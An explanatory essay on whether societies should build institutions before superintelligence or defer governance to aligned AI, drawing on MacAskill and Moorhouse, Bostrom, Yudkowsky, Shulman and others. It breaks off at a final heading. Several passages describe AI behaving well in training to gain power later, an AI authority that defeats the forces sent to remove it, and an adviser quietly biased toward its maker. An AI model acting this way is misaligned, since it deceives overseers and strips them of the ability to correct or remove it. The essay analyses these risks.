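# Preparing institutions before superintelligence, or relying on AI to manage the transition

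## What would it mean to prepare institutions, or to rely on AI instead?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who expect it to arrive disagree about how much a society must prepare beforehand. Some think the society first needs sound institutions. These are the lasting rules and organisations, such as legislatures, courts, agencies, treaties, elections and markets, through which it makes, enforces and corrects its decisions. Others think the only essential task is to make the AI reliably pursue the aims that people intend for it. Such an AI could then help with most of what remains, including working out how to govern.

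### An example: who may claim resources in space

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars nations from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, using it or occupying it. It is less clear whether a company may keep what it digs up there. A US statute, available on GovInfo, entitles American citizens to own and sell the space resources they recover commercially. Some states consider such laws incompatible with Article II and others defend them, according to NSS's *COPUOS 2025 Report* on the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space.

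The stakes are small today but could become enormous. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that the Earth intercepts only roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so whoever first built industry off the planet could outgrow everyone else without fighting anyone. They compare this with Russia, which expanded its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and still draws power from that land.

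Someone who favours preparation would settle the rules now. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, the research group that also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, suggests several. States could ban the ownership of certain kinds or quantities of space resources, or require multilateral approval before anyone claims them. They could also write a rule that would take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the Earth's.

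Diplomats are already working on something more modest, a set of principles on space resources. A COPUOS working group published a new draft in September 2026. The principles will not be binding, though Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, thinks they may become the foundation of international law on the subject. The group's chair hopes for consensus by 2027, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*. That may be optimistic, because COPUOS has 110 member states and takes every decision by unanimous agreement. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that in June 2026 it could not even adopt the report of its own session.

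Someone who would rather wait can cite the same record. Today's negotiators work slowly and know little about what a space industry will look like after decades of further invention. An aligned superintelligence could forecast that industry, search for a division that every party prefers to a scramble, and help check that the parties keep to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that waiting is often sensible. For instance, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, spending more today on searching for drugs by hand has limited value.

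Waiting for AI advice on how to govern space works only if the advice comes before somebody takes the asteroids. For the region beyond the Solar System, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a compromise in which states agree early that nobody will send out settlement probes for the time being, so that people can use superintelligence to work out how to govern settlement before it begins. They expected states to make major new space agreements by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. As of July 2026, however, Martinez reported no consensus even on holding the UN space summit proposed for 2027. The opportunity to set rules may stay open longer than MacAskill and Moorhouse thought, or states may fail to use it.

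### Superintelligence, the intelligence explosion and alignment

Nobody has built a superintelligence. Many researchers use a lower threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill and Moorhouse define as outperforming at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. AI might move from AGI to superintelligence quickly. The essay *The Problem* cites the board game Go as a precedent, because within about a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it an easier case than politics or medicine.

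An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, so that AI capabilities, and then technology in general, advance far faster than before. The argument that one is likely rests on growth rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, because most of it is human and human research effort grows slowly. They estimate that AI research effort is growing more than 500 times faster, but it is still too small to add much to the total. Once it is about as large as human effort, the total will grow at close to the AI rate, and they conclude that a century's worth of technological progress could then take less than a decade. The step from research effort to technological progress is the weaker part of the argument, because some research has to wait for physical experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect drug development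 and particle physics to speed up less than mathematics or computer science.

People do not speed up. In one thought experiment, all the technological change between 1925 and 2025 happens on schedule, but every human is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Parts of this picture were visible by late 2026. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem in analysis dating from 1991, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). Forecasting bears more directly on government. In early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that expert forecasters still beat the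 best language models. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues the aims people intended it to have. So far, developers have relied heavily on human evaluators to spot bad behaviour and penalise it in training. This method becomes less effective as systems do things that evaluators cannot follow, and a capable system with unintended aims could behave well during training to gain power later.

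Alignment also leaves open whose aims the AI pursues. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a dictator who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow his orders faithfully. Those systems are aligned with him, so the hope that an aligned superintelligence will sort out the remaining problems depends on an assumption about who will give it instructions.

### Well-ordered, stable and self-correcting societies

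Anyone who wants institutions to be ready needs some idea of what "ready" means. One standard comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls. For Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, a society is well ordered when it meets three conditions:

- Everyone accepts the same political conception of justice, and everyone knows that everyone else accepts it.
- The main political and social institutions satisfy that conception, and people know this or have good reason to believe it.
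- Citizens have an effective sense of justice. They understand the shared principles, can apply them, and for the most part act as the principles require.

The agreement covers only political justice. Rawls assumed that free people will always disagree about religion and philosophy. He called the idea "plainly a very considerable idealization" and used it to compare theories of justice, by asking whether each could serve as the public standard of a society of free and equal citizens.

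The philosopher Costa stresses that, for Rawls, institutions need more than rules with the right content to satisfy the principles of justice. Citizens must also know the principles, endorse them as fair and be motivated to follow them. Rawls also distinguishes social cooperation from activity coordinated by orders from an absolute central authority. So a society whose people neither understood nor endorsed its rules would not be well ordered, even if the rules were perfectly just and an AI administered them.

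In ordinary speech, a stable society is one that lasts, even if it lasts for bad reasons. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and go on replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Such a regime might survive for a very long time even if no one thought it just. Rawls used "stability" more narrowly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, he applied it to a just society whose members are committed enough to its principles that they eventually restore just institutions after a war or an economic crisis. Such a society has to last through its members' willing support, and it may change a good deal over time.

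A self-correcting society can discover that a law, policy or ruler is bad and do something about it. Elections, courts, and laws that expire unless a legislature renews them serve this purpose. Forethought cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. It also cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started to renegotiate after five years, and brought a definitive settlement into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

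Citizens can correct errors in this way while disagreeing deeply about justice, as they do in most democracies. A society can also agree about justice without being able to correct its errors. The reference entry *Well-ordered society* (2015) describes hypothetical societies, each well ordered around a different conception of justice. If those conceptions conflict, at least one society is organised around a mistaken one, and unanimous agreement could make the mistake harder to notice.

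Debates about AI often confuse whether a society is well ordered, whether it can correct its errors, whether it is peaceful, and whether it is just. Some existing societies may be able to correct their errors even if none is well ordered. An AI that kept the peace might still rule unjustly, and people might be unable to fix its rule if it went wrong.

### A ladder of reliance on AI

The phrase "relying on AI" is just as loose, covering everything from using a forecasting program to living under an AI ruler that nobody can dismiss. The table lists five levels of reliance and illustrates each with the space example.

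| Level | Who settles the matter | What people can still do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | People | Ignore the output | Software forecasts which asteroids companies will reach first |
| Adviser | People, after hearing a recommendation | Reject the advice | An AI drafts mining rules and states vote on them |
| Delegate | The AI, in the first instance | Overrule any single decision | AI negotiators reach a deal that governments may refuse |
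| Removable authority | The AI, with the final word in each case | Dismiss the AI or end its mandate | An AI registry awards claims until states vote to replace it |
| Irremovable authority | The AI | Only what the AI permits | An AI enforces a treaty that no party can leave |

Several of these arrangements resemble ones that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss. They expect AI policy advisers to help design better regulations. They also describe AI delegates that negotiate using both sides' secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget everything else. This would make it safer for rivals to be frank with each other. A government could still refuse the deal, but its decision would be poorly informed because it could not examine how the delegates reached it. The most extreme arrangement is "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement between two countries. The countries could set them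 up to run indefinitely, even if both later came to regret it.

A country can rely on AI at different levels in different areas. It might use AI as a tool in its courts, as an adviser in its finance ministry and as a delegate to run its power grid. It can also move up a level without explicitly deciding to, if officials stop checking recommendations that have nearly always been right.

The step from removable to irremovable authority matters most, and a society may take it without any change in the law. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* imagines that DARPA, a US military research agency, controls a superintelligence and refuses when Congress orders it to give the system up. The president sends the military to seize the data centres, and the superintelligence defeats it. Congress and the president keep all their formal powers throughout. The essay is about the people who control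 the AI, but an AI that held office itself could defy its overseers in the same way. The essay does describe two scenarios with some chance of avoiding this outcome. Still, when someone proposes a removable AI authority, it is fair to ask how people would remove it if it resisted.

### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement becomes easier to follow once these questions are apart:

- **Before:** what must people do before superintelligence exists?
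- **During:** who should make decisions in the transition, while capabilities are changing quickly?
- **After:** who should make decisions once people have an aligned superintelligence and the fastest changes are over?

Deferral means leaving a problem for aligned superintelligence to solve later. The case for it is about what to do before superintelligence arrives. Handover means giving AI systems lasting authority over political decisions because this is thought to serve human interests. The 2026 dispute over handover is mainly about what to do after superintelligence arrives.

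What to prepare now, who should decide during the transition, and whether AI should later hold lasting authority are separate questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others. For example, a voter might want states to agree now on temporary rules for space, and want laws that stop any one company or official from controlling the most capable AI. She might want elected governments to make the decisions during the transition, with AI advisers, and then to give the AI systems lasting authority if they have earned it. These views are consistent. She may even have a stronger reason to prepare than someone who opposes handover, because people cannot take back a grant of irremovable authority, and she will want sound institutions to make that decision. Her neighbour might prefer to leave most problems until superintelligent advice is available, but never let AI be more than an adviser.

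Preparing can also include relying on AI more. The steps MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend taking now include removing the bureaucratic obstacles that make advanced AI needlessly hard to use in government.

The answers do affect one another in practice, mainly through timing. Political terms usually last for years, and chief executives typically serve for about as long. If an intelligence explosion takes only months, the people in charge when it begins will still be in charge throughout, and they will have a large say in who makes decisions afterwards.

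## Why leave the hard problems to a future superintelligence?

The case for deferral fits into three lines. MacAskill and Moorhouse state it as an objection to their own proposals, and they report that the outlook behind it is common among people who expect superintelligence:

1. If superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and no other preparation will matter.
2. If superintelligence is aligned, people can use it to solve their other problems.
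3. So alignment is the only problem that needs work beforehand.

This argument appeals to both optimists and pessimists because its conclusion doesn't depend on how likely alignment is. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence turns out aligned, *A* how much other preparation would improve the outcome if it is aligned, and *M* how much it would improve the outcome if it is misaligned. The expected benefit of preparing is then *pA* + (1 − *p*)*M*. Premise 1 means that *M* = 0 and premise 2 that *A* = 0, so the benefit is zero whatever *p* is. If both premises hold, there is no reason to prepare by working on space law, for example, whether alignment has a 10% chance or a 90% chance.

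The argument works only if its premises hold almost exactly. If good institutions would improve an aligned future even slightly, *A* is above zero, and when the stakes are this high, a small *A* can justify a lot of work. The formula also holds *p* fixed, but rules that stop a company from rushing out a badly tested system would raise it. A defender of deferral would have to count writing those rules as alignment work.

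### Good's last invention

The British statistician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

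The passage, as Vinge (1993) quotes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, ends with Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations leave this out, including the one in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good expected the machine to explain how to control it, so he was willing to defer part of the alignment problem, which is the one task left to humans in the modern argument.

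Good also wrote that such machines "could even make useful political and economic suggestions", according to a Roanoke College page of quotations, and that human survival depended on building one early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would do so in the twentieth century. No one has built one yet, so a government that had put off its problems because of that forecast would still be waiting for the machine's help.

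### Letting AI work out what people want

Good's machine mainly invents things, but Bostrom's (2003) *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* extended the idea to ethics and government. Bostrom argued that, to the extent that ethical questions have correct answers people can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence, a superintelligence would answer them more accurately than humans. It would also be better at predicting the results of policies. He concluded that people would not need to answer many questions themselves "if we had or were about to get superintelligence". The words "about to get" mean that his argument also bears on which questions people should spend time on now, before superintelligence exists.

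Bostrom also suggested that such a machine could help with questions of values. People unsure how to judge an outcome could ask it to estimate how they would judge the outcome if they had more intelligence, better memories and a very long time to think carefully.

The AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, worked out a much fuller proposal of this kind. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. It is in box B. A helper who knows this and simply hands over box A has done what Fred said without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and proposes that the first superintelligence should act on the volition of humanity as a whole. To find it, the AI would predict what people would want under four changes:

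- **They knew more.** Fred would ask for box B.
- **They thought faster.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.
- **They were more the people they wished they were.** Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the plan if he hated him less. The killing is then no part of Fred's volition.
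- **They had grown up farther together.** The AI would model people who argue with and influence one another, since nobody forms their views alone in a padded cell.

The AI would then look for wishes that cohere. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would also need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. In Yudkowsky's example, people's distant future selves have an 80% chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

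This process was meant only as a starting point. Once the AI had a rough idea of humanity's volition, that volition could set a constitution or legislative procedure, or replace the AI with something else. Under this plan, people need a reliable way of asking what government they would want if they understood the matter better, but they don't need to design that government beforehand.

Yudkowsky argues that programmers should not write their favourite moral principles into a superintelligence, because moral views improve and doing so might make today's mistakes permanent. He points out how recently Black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and asks which present customs will look as bad to later generations. He adds that programmers are ordinary people who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else.

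Nobody has built such a system, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that the idea was unfinished. Within two days of writing the essay, he changed his mind about the rules for coherence because they might make the original design too hard to replace. He also accepted that human wishes might prove too chaotic to extrapolate, in which case the AI should stop, visibly and safely. Whatever institutions people still had would then have to deal with the unanswered questions, so even this very ambitious form of deferral leaves some reason to keep those institutions working.

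### What Bostrom deferred and what he did not

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this general approach "indirect normativity". People may not know what they truly want or what is morally right, and a guess based on present understanding is probably badly flawed. They could specify a method for finding the values and let the AI do some of the thinking, instead of writing a final list of values into it. Yudkowsky's proposal is one such method.

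The book also contains a "principle of epistemic deference". The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it as the view that people should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than theirs. This principle concerns what people should believe once they have the AI, whereas indirect normativity is a way of choosing the AI's aims. A legislature could follow the principle without giving up any power, by accepting an AI's forecast of a tax's effects and then voting on the tax.

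Bostrom concluded that some work besides alignment should not wait for superintelligence. The last chapter of his book, which Katja Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 29*, treats the value of a discovery as the benefit of having the information sooner. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy that benefit is small, and Bostrom repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, proves that its winner could have done something important and didn't. He recommends working on problems where the date matters, including AI safety, looking for considerations that would overturn current plans, and gathering capable people who can respond to new information.

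### How quickly AI could overtake early work

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI will "swamp" some early human effort, as in their example of searching for drugs by hand. To see how large the effect could be, suppose a hundred people spend five years, or 500 person-years, designing institutions for a world with superintelligence. A million AI workers who each match one human's yearly output would do as much in 500 ÷ 1,000,000 of a year, or a little under four and a half hours. If they instead match humans hour for hour and work around the clock, while the humans work about 2,000 hours a year, they would need about one hour.

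A million may be a low figure. In a July 2024 interview about government after AGI with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman spoke of effectively trillions of sophisticated AI minds.

The calculation assumes that the workers can split up the task and never have to wait. Adding workers doesn't speed up steps that must be done in order. Faster thinking does, but it doesn't make an election or a harvest come sooner. The table shows how long a million AI workers would take to do the same 500 person-years of work under different assumptions.

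| Type of task | At human speed | At 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the work can be split up | 4.4 hours | 2.6 minutes |
| One person-year of it must be done in sequence | About 1 year | About 4 days |
| The same, followed by a six-month wait | About 1.5 years | About 6 months |

Designing a voting system on paper is close to the top row, but testing it in a town, watching how parties exploit it and correcting it belongs in the bottom row, and the waiting might last several elections. So the swamping argument is strong for analysis, drafting and searching through options, but weaker for anything that has to run in the world before people know whether it works.

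The amount of labour is also an incomplete measure of what early work achieves. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord examined how the value of work on catastrophic risks depends on when people do it. Early workers know less about what the problem will be, which is a reason to wait, but they can set a field's direction, improve their own skills, recruit others, and start long projects in which each step depends on the last. If a small group persuades a government to ask a better question, the effects, good or bad, may be impossible for a much larger group to reverse later.

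### Problems nobody can foresee, and institutions that already struggle

Deferral also looks sensible because people may not know what to prepare for. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of discoveries packed into the ten years after 1925, and admit that even someone trying hard could not have come close to foreseeing many of the main challenges at the start. A committee that wanted to prepare for nuclear weapons in 1925 would have had to regulate them before anyone had discovered nuclear fission, and might have spent its time on rules for better battleships instead.

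But the same thought experiment makes waiting look dangerous. In the compressed decade, only about 200 days pass between the discovery of fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. Nobody could have written a nuclear treaty in 1925, and few legislatures could write one in 200 days. The best way to prepare for unknown problems may be to train officials to understand the technology and set up procedures for acting quickly. Governments can do both while deferring specific rules.

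Defenders of deferral can also argue that existing institutions handle even well-understood problems badly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings may partly explain the delay. Given this record, one might reasonably hope that a superintelligence would do better than human institutions. But unless someone changes the rule, the agency will still have to give 15 days' notice before it can act on the superintelligence's advice.

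### Shulman's account of government with AI advisers

Shulman has described in unusual detail how superhuman advice might improve government, using the COVID-19 pandemic as his example. He puts the economic damage at more than $10 trillion and thinks that even $100 billion a year on prevention would have been worth it. Honest AI advisers could have pointed this out in advance. In Wuhan, local officials may have played down the first cases to protect their careers. An AI adviser could have told them what served the country's aims, and following that advice would have given them an excuse if anyone blamed them for causing alarm. National leaders would have had their own AI advisers to read the conflicting reports and forecast how much an uncontrolled outbreak would hurt the regime.

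In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention blocked other organisations' tests while its own test was faulty. Shulman imagines an AI explaining to the president how this delay threatened his re-election. Such an AI could also have recommended challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine sooner, and listed each regulatory step likely to delay them. By his estimate, European governments that haggled over vaccine prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved.

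The advice works without officials becoming more public-spirited, because it shows them how a better policy serves something they already want, such as re-election or an excuse. This is more realistic than expecting leaders to simply obey the wisest adviser.

Shulman tells the story with hindsight that an adviser in January 2020 would not have had. He accepts that it is hard to train AI on large political and economic events because there is only one history. A Go program can learn from millions of separate games, while a model that has learned about the 2008 recession has also learned something about unemployment and health in the same years. He still expects AI to forecast the economy much better than today's economists. The results of the 2026 Metaculus Cup make that easier to believe, but a forecasting contest does not show whether an adviser can run a vaccination campaign.

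He also wants people to work on more than alignment. He wants AI systems in the army and police to refuse to take part in a coup, under rules that several political factions have audited and that only broad agreement can change. He thinks people may need to work hard on ways to check AI advice, since a voter who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI has good reason to question the answer. His optimism about superintelligent government therefore depends on some institutional work that would wait until later under the three-line argument.

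### Who gets to use an aligned superintelligence?

Premise 2 depends on the phrase "people can use it", and those people might be a dictator or a company's directors. Bostrom warned in 2003 that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think humans could use AI to seize power before AI could take over by itself, because AI systems need less capability to help willing, already powerful humans than to act alone. If such a group succeeds, it will control the later superintelligence, so asking that superintelligence to restore a balance of power will not help.

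Coherent extrapolated volition would in theory solve the problem of who controls the AI, since the AI would answer to everybody. But somebody must still decide to build that AI instead of an obedient one, and Yudkowsky relies on the programmers' professional ethics for that decision. A government with a legal duty to share control, or a company whose rivals can inspect its models, would offer firmer protection, but people would have to set up either one before the system was finished.

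The argument also leaves out AI that falls between its two premises. A system might never try to seize power but still give poor advice on questions where nobody can check the answer. For example, it might forecast inflation accurately but be slightly too favourable to its maker whenever someone asks about regulation. Such a system fits neither premise 1, because preparation would still be useful, nor premise 2, because people could not safely hand it all their other problems. They would need courts, auditors and a press able to find out which of its answers to trust.

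Finally, deferral depends on superintelligence arriving reasonably soon. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. If he is right, deferral could mean living with bad institutions for a long time, while early work would bring benefits throughout the wait. Even if superintelligence comes quickly, some problems may arise before it does or be too advanced to fix by the time it can help.

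### Fukuyama's objection: good plans that nobody carries out

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Fukuyama doubts that an aligned superintelligence would be enough, even in the hands of a well-meaning government. He describes a talk in which an engineer from a leading AI firm suggested that AGI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like. The obstacles are that residents do not want to pay more for water, unionised workers fear that automation will take their jobs, shop owners do not want their streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs also buy water cheaply, resell it at extortionate prices, and threaten anyone who interferes. A superintelligence might understand these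 obstacles, he writes, but would have no way to overcome them.

Fukuyama makes a similar point about physical goods. Designers improve a product by building it, watching it fail and changing it, and he thinks no amount of intelligence could replace this process with simulations of how materials behave. This claim is too strong for fields such as computational biology, where MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulation to speed up research. But somebody would still have to lay the pipes that supply a city with water.

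His political objection is harder to answer. A defender of deferral might reply that political skill is part of intelligence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skills, so a superintelligence would be better than the best human politicians at building a coalition. It could look for a package that gives each opponent a reason to agree, with guaranteed jobs for the current water workers, night-time roadworks for the shops, low charges for poor households, and a loan that the finance minister can repay with the money saved by reducing leaks. If AI has also made the country much richer, the compensation becomes easier to afford.

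Shulman adds that the leader who wants the reform need not convince everyone. Leaders often fail because they have too few competent people they trust to carry a decision through each department, and AI would end that shortage. Politicians would also have a strong reason to deliver results even if only 5% of voters asked AI which party would leave them better off and voted accordingly.

There is some evidence that AI can change minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. Follow-up work suggested that the model succeeded mainly by presenting relevant facts. This is encouraging for the water engineer whose neighbours believe a false rumour about the new pipes, but less relevant to the worker who correctly believes he will lose his job. MacAskill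 and Moorhouse also worry that people surrounded by persuasive AI may become more stubborn and ignore good advice along with bad.

This reply deals fairly well with residents, workers and shopkeepers, because each of them would accept the new system on some terms. It deals less well with the armed water sellers, who profit from the shortage, because paying them to stop may encourage others to take their place. An honest mayor could use AI to plan a police operation against them, but would still need legal authority and police officers, human or robotic, who obey. If the mayor takes a share of the sellers' profits, an AI aligned with the mayor would help protect the sellers. Such cases are part of why putting an aligned AI in office is attractive, and the blogger Scott Alexander has argued for doing so. But the mayor would have to give up the office first, and has the same reasons to refuse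 that as to refuse the pipes.

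## Which problems cannot wait for superintelligence?

The three-line argument for deferral fails wherever a problem, or the best chance of solving it, comes before superintelligence does. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse set out when this happens and apply their conditions to "grand challenges", the consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions that an intelligence explosion would force on society. A development counts as a grand challenge if how people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between immediate extinction and the best future that morally perfect people could build together.

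### Problems that arrive first

MacAskill and Moorhouse give public debate as one example. AI may be able to distort or greatly improve a society's reasoning before anyone can use AI to govern such systems competently. People already spend around ten billion dollars a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising, so there is plenty of money for better persuasion. It is unclear how soon the problem will become serious. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Hackenburg and colleagues (2024), who found that leading models wrote only marginally more persuasive text than people did.

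In *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond points out that once AI matches human experts, companies can copy it into billions of artificial workers. He expects the resulting economic upheaval to overwhelm existing institutions before anyone develops superintelligence. People would then have to manage superintelligence with institutions that were already failing.

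In the Foundation for American Innovation's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Hammond argues that the size and reach of a government depend partly on the cost of monitoring people and gathering information. AI changes those costs quickly, and private organisations adopt it faster than governments do. Private organisations also face fewer legal limits. In the US, a suspect could use the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination to refuse even a near-perfect AI lie detector, but most private organisations have no such restriction. Hammond concludes that liberal governments will weaken relative to the rest of society. He cites ride-sharing apps as a small-scale precedent. In markets like New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and control of the market passed from a public commission to private platforms.

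The third part of *AI and Leviathan* describes a scenario that runs to about 2045. The most powerful models turn out to be easy to control, but AI-assisted lawsuits swamp the courts, tax audits collapse as AI accountants complicate everyone's affairs, and regulators lose track of the economy. Engineers then finish training a superintelligence, and no government is strong enough to stop them from switching it on.

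Hammond offers this as informed speculation, and the argument depends heavily on how quickly superintelligence follows human-level AI. Courts and tax agencies decay over years. If a company made that step in a few months, most of the decay would not happen before superintelligence arrived. If the step takes a decade, a government that has put off reform will face the most dangerous stage with weaker courts and agencies than it has today.

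### Opportunities that close early

People have to start early on some problems that arrive late, partly because early choices set precedents. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the internet still reflects early decisions about technical protocols and about laws such as Section 230, which shields American websites from most liability for what their users post. Decisions about AI agents, such as who is liable for the harm they cause, could last as long. Countries are also setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how many drones they build once AI makes drone armies cheap.

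Some problems also cannot wait because the work takes years. Superintelligence would not necessarily make treaty negotiations much faster, since governments would still have to agree. People learn slowly too, so if humans keep making the important decisions, a minister who first hears of an intelligence explosion after it has started will have little time to study it.

People can also lose the power to act if they wait. Machine-learning researchers influence AI companies today by choosing where to work, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they form a union whose members would refuse to work for any company or government that crosses certain lines. Most of this influence will disappear once AI automates machine-learning research. A strike would then put little pressure on a company, even if a superintelligence advised the union on how to run it.

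### A bargain that rivals can make only beforehand

Superintelligence is least able to restore the opportunity to make agreements before anyone knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and the winner will control all the world's future resources. The weaker country has a 20% chance of winning and the stronger has 80%. Before the race ends, they could agree that the weaker country will get 20% of the resources and the stronger 80%, whoever wins.

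Suppose also that each country values a share *x* of the resources at √*x*. This means that extra resources matter less to a country the more it already has, as an extra thousand dollars matters less to a millionaire. Both countries then prefer the agreement:

| | Value of racing | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker country | 0.2 × √1 = 0.20 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |
| Stronger country | 0.8 × √1 = 0.80 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |

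The weaker country would accept as little as a guaranteed 4% of the resources, because √0.04 = 0.20. The stronger would accept 64%, because √0.64 = 0.80. Together they need only 68% to be as well off as if they raced, which leaves 32% to bargain over. If one country's chance of winning is *p*, the share left over is 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p*(1 − *p*). This share is 50% when the race is even and shrinks towards zero as one country's victory becomes certain.

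Once the race is over, the winner has everything, which it values at 1. Giving up 20% would reduce that value to 0.89, and the loser has nothing to offer in return. The winner therefore has no self-interested reason to make the deal then, even though it would have gained from making it before.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) reaches the same result with countries that are more averse to risk. In its example, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources, the loser gets one, and each country values resources by their logarithm. If the odds are even, 98% of the total is left to bargain over. If one country has a 99% chance of winning, less than 9% is left.

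Forethought also argues that delay, on average, reduces the amount left to bargain over. In the square-root example, suppose the race is even today, but by next year one country will have an 80% chance of winning. The amount left to bargain over will then fall from 50% to 32%, whichever country is ahead.

These calculations rest on assumptions that may not hold for real governments. A leader who wanted as many resources as possible, and valued the last tenth of them as much as the first, would value a guaranteed 20% no more than a 20% chance of everything. Overconfidence could also prevent a deal. If each country believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 64%, and no division will satisfy both. Such overconfidence could easily arise if the countries keep their best AI systems secret from each other.

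The bargain also fails unless something can enforce it against the winner. Suppose the weaker country would keep its promise but the stronger would not. The weaker country would then get its 20% only if it won the race itself, so signing would be worth 0.2 × 0.45 ≈ 0.09 to it, less than half the value of racing. Imperfect enforcement can still be enough. A weaker country that intends to keep its word gains from signing if the deal has more than about a 31% chance of binding a victorious rival. The stronger country would need a chance of about 47%.

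Forethought describes several ways to bind a winner:

- The countries could grow in step, with each able to retaliate if the other pulled ahead. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked in a similar way, by limiting missile defences so that both superpowers remained vulnerable.
- They could jointly build an AI-controlled military force strong enough to punish either of them.
- They could start with a shorter agreement and renegotiate it. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be.

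A country might defeat the first arrangement by developing a decisive technology in secret. Renegotiation would favour whichever country had become stronger in the meantime, which would remove much of the benefit of agreeing before anyone knew which country that would be. Forethought is unsure whether such a large deal is possible, but is more hopeful than not.

An early deal can also be a bad one. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people did not know what the vouchers were worth and sold them almost immediately for very little, which left a small group of insiders extremely rich. A country could make the same mistake on a far larger scale if it signed away most of the future before it understood what it was selling.

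The same logic applies inside a country, where enforcement is easier because courts and police already exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nearly all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that control through AI, those people will have more reason and more power to resist limits.

### Getting better AI help, and getting it sooner

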